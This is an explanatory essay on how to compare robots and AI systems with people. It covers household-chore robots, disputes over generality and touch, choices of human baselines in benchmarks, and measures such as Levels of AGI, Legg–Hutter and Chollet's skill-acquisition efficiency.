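A small change to the interface could matter as much as a new model. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control rose from 6% to 32% when it got a cursor that reported which object lay at a chosen point and how far away it was. Newer models also did better at steering a four-legged robot in maze and search tasks, and the best scored 54 out of 100. But none of the models could guide a real robot through one lap of the office corridors using vision. These tests had no human baseline, and the simulator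 for the legged robots paused during direct control while the model chose its next move, so the results don't show how the models compare with a person using the same controls.

In another experiment, people and a model used the same robot. For *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams, one with Claude's help, and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the faster team took 181 minutes and the model took less than ten.

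After some practice, people steering the robot by hand could nudge the ball back. The model's program failed because it got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with too little control. The volunteers who got as far as writing a program to fetch the ball also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked, so the robot's body was good enough. The hard part was seeing how one push had gone wrong and adjusting the next, which the volunteers could do by hand but did not manage to program.

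### How robots did at six household chores

Comparisons on one robot show what is missing from that robot. To find out what any robot can do at home, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence task by task for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. For each task they took the best autonomous robot of any shape, and gave it one of five grades in February 2026:

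- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, and it pays.

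| Chore | Grade | What robots had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat; made a sandwich and an omelette | Complete pasta or salad recipes; learning a new recipe from a few demonstrations |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picked up a can and poured, with spills | Care with leaves and furniture; unfamiliar plants |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher; wiped surfaces; put things away | One robot doing the whole job |
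| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building; dropped one in an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded towels, T-shirts and jeans | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |

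No household chore reached grade four, but warehouse picking had reached grade five, with reliability above 99%, because a company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots.

The robot's success rate at laundry depended on the item. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person on simple items, at least ten times as long on jeans, and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt.

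DYNA Robotics chose a narrower job. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate (about five failures). The robot later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. However, napkins and towels are more uniform than the items in a household wash.

DYNA's speed figure is harder to interpret. A robot that folds 850 napkins in a day takes about 100 seconds on each. If it worked at 60% of human speed, as Rivière and Denain report, a person would need about a minute per napkin. That seems slow unless the fold was elaborate, so a buyer should ask whom the company timed.

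Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy bedrooms, using data from about 104 homes, then tested it in new homes. It put clothes in laundry baskets, put other items away and made beds, though it often needed more than one try. It did nearly as well as a comparison model that had been trained in the test homes. This is good evidence of transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training. A later model from the company folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

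Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck. Robots had hardly shown it for the other four chores. Even a robot that can work in a new kitchen may not cope with dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that is nearly full. Speed matters less, because a robot that spends half an hour on the laundry still saves its owner the work.

Laboratory results since February support this concern. In the June study by Zhou and colleagues, the model that scored 8.3% with the cups and the pen was a version of π0.5. In their simulated tests, π0.5 did well when an object was near its position in the training data, but its success rate fell steeply as they moved the object further away. A model can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom and still fail at a simple task on a different robot, so a demonstration in a new home doesn't show that its skills transfer in general.

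Epoch's grades combine body and control, but some of the gaps clearly belong to one or the other. Loki Robotics' machine has only one arm and cannot close a trash bag. Having one arm is a limit of its body, even when a person steers it. The company also used teleoperation for many unusual cases. A video of 1X's Neo robot watering plants did not appear to show autonomous control, so it is evidence mainly about Neo's body.

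Broad averages are less helpful because they depend on the choice of tasks and don't separate a weak gripper from a weak controller. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, which is consistent with a 95% success rate on T-shirts.

### Ten steps at 95% each

Most household chores involve many steps, and a success rate for one step can give far too hopeful a picture of the whole. Suppose a chore has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. If any failure ruins the chore, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of finishing is

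0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The robot fails 40% of the time. To complete all ten steps 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% at each step, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

With DYNA's napkins, by contrast, a bad fold does not affect the next napkin, so the robot can fail five times and still fold nearly the whole pile.

A second try makes a robot much more reliable. In a ten-step chore where each try at a step fails 5% of the time, a robot that notices every failure and can repeat the step once gets a step wrong only when both tries fail. That happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the robot completes the whole chore 0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 98% of the time. But the robot has to notice the failure and still be able to try again. It can pick up a shirt it dropped, but it can't repair a glass it shattered. Mistakes in cooking are especially hard to correct, because the food keeps cooking while the robot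 tries again.

Failures also tend to be concentrated in certain homes. Suppose each step always succeeds in half of all homes and succeeds 90% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is still 95% per step, but the ten-step chore works every time in the first group and only 35% of the time in the second. A buyer needs to know which group her home is in, so results from homes new to the robot are more useful to her than a better average from the laboratory.

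### How dishwashers and robot vacuums avoid the problem

A dishwasher sprays water throughout a closed box, so it can clean plates without recognising, locating or grasping them. Its makers succeeded by leaving the parts of the job that need sight and careful hands to a person, who scrapes the plates, puts them in the rack and takes them out again.

A robot vacuum has to find its way around a house, but it doesn't have to be precise. If it misses some crumbs by ten centimetres, it can get them on the next pass, whereas a gripper that closes ten centimetres to one side of a glass fails to pick it up. Rivière and Denain give this difference as the main reason robots that move around are ahead of robots that handle things. The vacuum's owner may also have to pick up socks and cables before it starts.

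Robot cleaners and lawn mowers are already a market of about $10 billion. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at $20,000. It would do many of the chores that appliances leave to people. The humanoid maker Figure has shown its robot loading and unloading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the wash. The robot was about 40% slower than a person and could not handle forks and knives, and Figure had not shown that it could do the job in another kitchen.

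Using a general-purpose robot with a dishwasher is less elegant than either machine alone, but it makes sense. The dishwasher is already excellent at removing food from plates, so the robot does not need to learn to scrub.

### The dispute over touch and the humanoid body

Companies that build humanoids argue that homes and tools suit the human body, so a robot with that body could do any manual job if it had good enough control. Figure's chief executive has contrasted millions of kinds of robot for separate tasks with a single humanoid that could do them all. On this view, intelligence is the limiting factor, and the way to improve it is to train models on large amounts of video of people using their hands.

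The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, calls the expectation that humanoid robots will soon replace people at manual work "pure fantasy thinking". He accepts that learning from vast amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but argues that in each case engineers had first found a way to capture the right data. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so a video of a hand leaves out much of what the hand is doing.

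People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numb, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

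That experiment supports Brooks only up to a point. Touch made the woman quicker and surer, but she could still light the match without feeling in her fingertips. She did have feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the forces in her muscles. Taking four times as long is also within the range for present robots, which Rivière and Denain put at three to ten times slower than people.

Stronger evidence against Brooks comes from a set of household challenges for humanoids that his close colleague Benjie Holson proposed. Holson thought some of them would need a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence then trained robots guided only by cameras to put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with vision and a simple gripper.

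These results refute the claim that these particular tasks need touch sensors, but they don't establish that the robot has human dexterity. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's challenge tasks at about 52%. The robot was about five times slower than a person at using the key. The company did not show it opening any other lock, whereas a person who has learned to use a key can unlock almost any door with the right key.

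The controller that Li and colleagues trained is similar. It received no touch readings, and operators used it to turn screwdrivers and swing hammers. But it did receive the object's exact position and angle from a motion-capture system in the laboratory. This precision may make up for some of the missing touch, and an ordinary home would have no such system.

Brooks also doubts that the human shape is necessary. Factories mostly use grippers with two parallel fingers, or suction cups, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Physical Intelligence got its laundry and kitchen results with robot arms rather than a walking humanoid. Legs and human height don't help a robot fold a shirt, though they may help it climb stairs and reach high shelves.

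Both sides have money at stake. Figure and Tesla hope to sell humanoids, while Brooks's company makes wheeled machines for warehouses and has had to answer investors who expect humanoids to replace its robots. He thinks profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The two sides may be right about different chores. Folding towels needs little force, and Holson estimates that a precision of one to three centimetres is enough, so better control could improve folding a lot without touch. For a button or a match, the change-the-controller test could help if researchers ran it twice, first with cameras alone and then with touch readings sent to both the operator and the model. If the operator did much better with touch, the robot had lacked a sense it needed, and if the model still failed with the same readings, the robot lacked adequate control as well.

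## How general human skill is, and which human to compare with

We can compare a machine with a person by how well each does a task or by how many different tasks each can do, and the two comparisons often give opposite rankings. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that people who rank all intelligence on a single line put narrow AI below human beings even where it outperforms them, because its range of tasks is so small. They assume that the human range is large, which some researchers dispute.

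### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

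Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" and compared them to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. He argued that a system with such an architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. In his view, it is amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, let alone science and the 747.

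### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make LeCun's case at greater length. They describe two reasons for calling people general: an average educated person can do many things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and people can specialise in any job, whether plumbing or advanced mathematics. They call both reasons circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality by what people do and then concludes that people are general.

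This is a fair objection to that definition, but there are other definitions. One is based on how many kinds of task a system can take on without anybody redesigning it, including tasks its origins didn't prepare it for. This definition doesn't mention human beings, and people do far better by it than washing machines and somewhat better than cats.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Ordinary computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. People admire his play because humans in general are bad at the game.

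The best human chess may be far below what is possible, but we can't infer from this how many other things people can learn. Someone who is mediocre at forty trades has a wide range, even if a specialist machine could beat her at each one. The same problem affects the argument that an average person isn't general because she can't play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, since this tests only her level at two tasks and not the range of tasks she can learn.

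Echolocation is a better example, because most people can't do it at all. But some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though bats do it much better.

### Do finite memory and time answer Hassabis?

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are close to Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

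A system with a fixed amount of memory can store only a tiny fraction of the possible rules once the number of inputs is large enough. A row of *n* switches, each on or off, has 2ⁿ settings. A rule that answers yes or no for every setting can give either answer to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. With ten switches, that is already about 10³⁰⁸. A memory of *M* bits has only 2ᴹ possible states, so it can't distinguish more than 2ᴹ rules. To be able to store whichever rule it was given about 60 switches, a system would need 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144,000 terabytes.

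No finite system, whether a brain or a computer, can learn everything, so the argument can't show that people are specialised compared with anything else. Nearly all of these rules also have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answers, and nobody needs to learn rules like that. Problems in science, trades and games have a great deal of structure, and the calculation doesn't show what share of them people can learn.

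Finite memory and time therefore rule out universal intelligence in practice, but Hassabis had already conceded this. His appeal to Turing machines has a different weakness, which is that being able to run any program doesn't help a system find the right one. His argument depends on people being able to *learn* a huge variety of things, and only evidence about what they have learned can show that.

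The invention of chess and aircraft is evidence that human skill is general, but it took many people working over many generations, and no individual could design and build a 747 alone. Comparisons with a machine should therefore separate the abilities of one person from those of humanity as a whole. If a language model does better than a lawyer at law and better than a doctor at medicine, it has a combination of skills that very few individuals have, even if it never beats the best in either field.

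The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) attacks the idea of general intelligence on different grounds, arguing in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He thinks evolution built the mind by bundling many specialised programs, for example for judging spatial relations or reading emotional expressions. If he is right, there may be no single general mechanism in the brain. But a bundle of specialised programs can still handle a wide range of problems, and Tooby himself says that the range grows as programs are added. The hard part is deciding which program to use when, as Wheeler found with mechanisms like the cricket's.

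### Narrow skills in people

Psychologists have good evidence that individual human skills are narrow. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, while a beginner could replace only a few. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. He had relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns, rather than on a better memory in general.

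Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that expert chess players know tens of thousands of chunks, which are of little use outside chess. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between skills with little in common. Knowing how to cook spaghetti Bolognese helps with cooking chicken pasta, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

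Sala and Gobet tested for far transfer by pooling experiments in which children had chess lessons, music lessons or exercises for working memory, which is the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The children then took tests of other abilities, such as mathematics, reading and reasoning. The table gives the trained children's advantage in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

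| Training | All experiments | Compared with children who did no special activity | Compared with children who did a different activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | No separate figure | 0.10 (one experiment) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the fairest test. Children may do better because they expect the lessons to help or enjoy doing something new, and a different activity can have the same effects. In experiments that allowed for this, the benefits of music and working-memory training nearly vanished. The evidence on chess is more limited, because only one experiment made this comparison. Working-memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations.

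These results apply to typically developing children and young adolescents. Researchers still disagree about music, partly because they disagree about which tests count as near transfer. But the general pattern fits what Chase and Simon found.

### Why one good result means more for a person

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet's explanation is that people who are already good at such tests are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

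A narrow test result can be informative about a person because many human abilities tend to go together. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. If a student does well on it, we can reasonably predict that she will be a competent lawyer, although the exam tests only part of what lawyers do. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern of related abilities *g*. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker dismisses the concept of "general intelligence" as meaningless, but he explicitly excludes *g* from that criticism.

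A machine's abilities need not go together as a person's tend to. Playing chess well is weak evidence that a child can learn algebra quickly, but it is no evidence that a chess program can, so anyone judging the program has to test it on algebra.

People have a general ability to learn, although the skills they acquire are narrow. Chess lessons may do little for a child's reading, but the same child can also have reading lessons and later train as a shearer, a welder or an accountant. Nobody has time to learn thousands of trades, but most people could have learned any one of a very large number of them.

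Viewed only as skills, Magnus Carlsen's chess and a computer's chess can both look narrow, but Carlsen can also learn to drive, cook or speak another language without anyone redesigning him. So when a machine shears sheep well, a judge should ask what it would take for the machine to do a second job. If engineers would have to spend two years writing new software, they would be doing much of the general learning themselves.

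### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of general intelligence. A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They propose to measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, because nobody could test every skill separately.

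Measuring learning is a good idea, since the ability to learn separates Carlsen from a chess program. People also look better by this measure than they did in the argument about Carlsen. LeCun has since set an even stricter test. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he says real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without any prior training.

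Learning speed can be measured in time or in number of attempts. Suppose a person learns to stack cups after 20 attempts in an hour, while a robot needs 20,000 simulated attempts, completed in ten minutes. The robot learns in a sixth of the time but needs a thousand times as many attempts. Prior experience also affects learning speed. A pianist will learn the organ faster than a beginner will, because skills carry over between similar tasks (near transfer), but that doesn't make her a better learner in general. François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency is meant to allow for this. It is defined as how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

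Choosing the tasks is another difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the proposal to tasks that have utility, but they do not define utility and consider its exact definition largely irrelevant to their argument. The definition matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the measure, because different definitions could easily reverse the ranking of two systems. One judge might weight tasks by the wages people earn for them, and another by how many households need them.

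They also think researchers should stop tying their tests to human performance, except as a useful reference early on. But their own definition requires a system to exceed people, and checking that requires measuring how well people do.

### Choosing the people

A company that calls its machine superhuman is making a claim about people as well as about the machine, and the claim about people needs evidence too. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe how to build a human baseline for a broad comparison. Their paper comes from Google DeepMind, and it covers ten mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They recommend the following steps:

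1. Recruit a large sample of adults who represent the population and have at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
2. Give them the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability.
4. Estimate the uncertainty, which can come from poor tasks, from tests that measure the wrong ability, and from random variation in the system's answers.

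Testing a random sample of adults would show how a system compares with adults in general, but it would be much weaker evidence that the system could beat the best people. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. In a random sample of ten people, the chance of including anyone from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Raising it to 95% takes around 300 people. For a specialised skill like shearing, even 300 random adults might not include a single competent person, so researchers have to look for experts.

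Three recent tests take quite different approaches to human comparison. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the players have to work out for themselves. Its organisers tested 486 members of the public, according to *VISTA* (2026). *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with experts at designing experiments. The experts had worked at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build working AI agents.

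| | ARC-AGI-3 | TasteVal | AppSci-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ten per game, all new to it | At least two experts per task, 24 in all | Two per task |
| Time | 20 minutes per game, with a cutoff at 30 | 4–16 paid hours of preparation, then the same limit as the AI | About four hours |
| Help | No instructions for the particular game | An AI coder, but no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results | An AI coding assistant |
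| Result used as "human" | Near the middle of those who finished the level | The best attempt at each task | Each attempt separately |

All three choices are defensible, but they measure different things. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline measures how efficiently a successful beginner plays. It leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so a typical beginner would do worse. The organisers also kept a game only if at least two people had completed it. This ensures that people can complete the games, but it removes any game that reveals what people can't do, which partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about blind spots.

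In AppSci-Bench, the "human" scores come from people working with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they were compared with. Two people did each task, and on most tasks the agent did worse than the stronger of the two. This can help a manager decide whether to let the model work alone, but it doesn't show how the agent or the people using AI would compare with someone who had no AI help. With only two people per task, the result can also depend on who happened to sign up.

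### Effort, pay and imaginary people

Participants in online studies don't always try hard. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers recruited 517 people online and screened out those who failed attention checks, but scores still varied widely. The researchers thought this variation often reflected effort rather than ability, so they used the 80th-percentile score from 20 attempts at each problem to represent an average person who was paying attention.

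Using the 80th-percentile human result on each task may correct for laziness, but it can also set a baseline that no real person would be expected to reach. Suppose 20 people each have a 30% chance of solving each problem. The 80th-percentile result is a success if at least five of them succeed, which happens about 76% of the time. The baseline would therefore be 76%, although each person averages 30%. Taking the best attempt at each task has a similar effect, because a different person may be best each time.

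Paying people more for correct answers doesn't always make them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus for accuracy and 68.9% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters may already have been trying hard, or the bonus may have been too small to matter.

Older claims of superhuman language ability often relied on weak baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. In one, people who weren't dictionary experts had to decide whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, without being given the list of senses. On some other tasks, the "human" answer was a majority vote among four or five people, which can be more accurate than any one of them. Some of the human scores came from only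 100 examples. If people get 80% of those right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a model that scores 85% may not be better.

### How the baseline can reverse the verdict

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and its leaderboard lists people at 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the figure should be about 53%, based on the organisers' own technical paper. A model that solves 70% of the puzzles is therefore well ahead of people or far behind them, depending on which figure the judge uses.

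The gap is so large because the organisers admitted only puzzles that at least two people had solved. This doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. On the earlier ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the human score of 98% came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The organisers designed the newer puzzles to be harder, but anyone comparing 98% with 100% would probably think they were slightly easier for people.

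Comparing the model with either number could not show that it was superhuman, because a score above 53% would only make it better than an average participant and no score can exceed 100%. A judge would need the scores of the best individuals, or another measure, such as speed, on which the best people still have room to improve.

A human baseline can also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. The models and the people made their forecasts at different times, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment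 that becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

### A baseline for the shearing machine

Which people to choose depends on what the company claims. For a sheep-shearing machine, it might make any of these claims:

| Claim | People to compare with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It is superhuman | The best shearers, such as competition winners | Their own gear, time to prepare and a good reason to try hard |
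| It is worth buying | Shearers whom a farmer could actually hire | Whole working days with an ordinary flock |
| It learns as fast as a person | People who have never sheared | The same number of practice sheep and the same instruction |

A machine could easily pass the second test and fail the first, and a farmer would have no reason to mind. All three comparisons should measure speed, cuts to the skin, and the amount of wool left on the sheep, since a shearer can go faster if she doesn't care about the last two.

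The company should also publish enough detail for others to check the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that would work just as well for shearing: the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, their results, their working conditions, and any important differences between their test and the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or impractical.

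## Measuring breadth and the ability to learn new tasks

A human baseline shows how well a machine does one task. Generality also depends on breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can already do, and on how easily it learns new ones. A system can have one without the other. A phrasebook that covers forty languages has breadth but no ability to learn another. A newborn baby can't speak yet but could learn any of those languages.

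### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places systems on a grid that rates performance and breadth separately. To count as general, a system has to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People hired online for small tasks |
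| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None by 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

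AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, Stockfish plays chess, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). All three reached the highest performance level in the narrow column. ChatGPT was four levels lower, in the general column. A shearing machine that gets better at shearing can reach a higher level, but it stays in the narrow column however much it improves.

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, which for a shearing machine means shearers.

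The generality axis is much cruder than the performance axis. Stockfish plays one game and AlphaZero's method mastered three, but both are in the narrow column. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or say how many count as most. Language models appear twice, as emerging systems overall and as competent ones at a few tasks such as writing short essays. The grid is useful for stating exactly what someone is claiming about a system, but anyone judging that claim has to find the tests elsewhere.

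### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, so the total score is a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
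|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has had several successors, so these totals are an outdated guide to current models. Profiling a model by ability is still useful because it shows differences that a total doesn't. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which can't be seen from its total of 57%.

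The total also depends on giving every ability the same weight. If memory storage counted for half of the points and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the total, pointing out that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

They also warn that developers can cover up a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may seem to have them if it rereads a very long record of the conversation each time, but this is expensive and fails when the record gets too long.

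Like the grid, the profile leaves out physical skill, so it can't be used to judge how well a household robot uses its hands. Each ability has a maximum of ten points, so the profile can't identify a superhuman system either, and it would give the chess engine Stockfish almost no points.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Shane Legg, who was also one of the people behind the *Levels of AGI* grid, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter on a measure that makes no reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

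Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

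Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others scores 0.5. One that is perfect only in the most complex environment scores 0.125. A generalist that gets 0.6 everywhere scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, slightly more than the first specialist.

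The next table keeps the three agents as they are and changes only the weights.

| Weights | Specialist in the simplest | Specialist in the most complex | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, 2 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| K = 1, 3 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.413 |
| Equal weights of 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Adding one bit of complexity to each of the two harder environments would put a specialist ahead of the generalist. This can easily happen because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, which would add a lot to a chess program's score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitable choice of language can bring almost any programmable agent close to the top score.

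No program can compute K for every string, even after a language is chosen. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the first string of digits whose shortest description is over a million bits. But the longer program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, reject the measure for practical use for this reason. Legg and Joel Veness tested simple agents on a rough version of it, using environments made from randomly generated short programs, which removes the need to calculate K. This works for comparing learning algorithms, but it doesn't help a farmer judge a shearing machine, because random programs don't resemble the task of shearing sheep.

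### A method that learns several games and a player that knows one

The grid and the ability profile mainly measure what a system can do when it is tested. To measure learning, a judge first has to decide what is doing the learning, and AlphaZero shows why this is easy to get wrong.

Silver and colleagues (2018) gave AlphaZero the rules of a game but no advice about strategy. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The system played against itself, starting with random moves, and the network learned from the results. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, the chess player beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing six. The same method produced players that beat the best programs at shogi and Go.

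However, the chess player and the Go player were separate networks. The chess network takes in a chessboard and outputs chess moves, so it can't play Go. The name "AlphaZero" refers both to a learning method that suits several board games and to a trained player that can play only one of them. The claim that AlphaZero mastered three games is true of the method, while the superhuman result at chess was achieved by a player trained only for chess.

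The method is not very general either. For each game, people had to supply the rules and decide how to represent the board and the moves. In training, the program also played about 44 million games of chess against itself. Someone who played one game an hour, sixteen hours a day, for sixty years would finish about 350,000, so the program had about 125 lifetimes of practice.

### Chollet's measure of learning

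In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates the learner from what it produces. He calls a training method like AlphaZero's an intelligent system and the trained network a skill program. High skill in the program is poor evidence of the system's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

His measure of skill-acquisition efficiency compares what a system achieves with what it was given. In simplified notation, it is

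I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E)].

- The average runs over a stated **scope** of tasks. Chollet wants this to consist of tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale.
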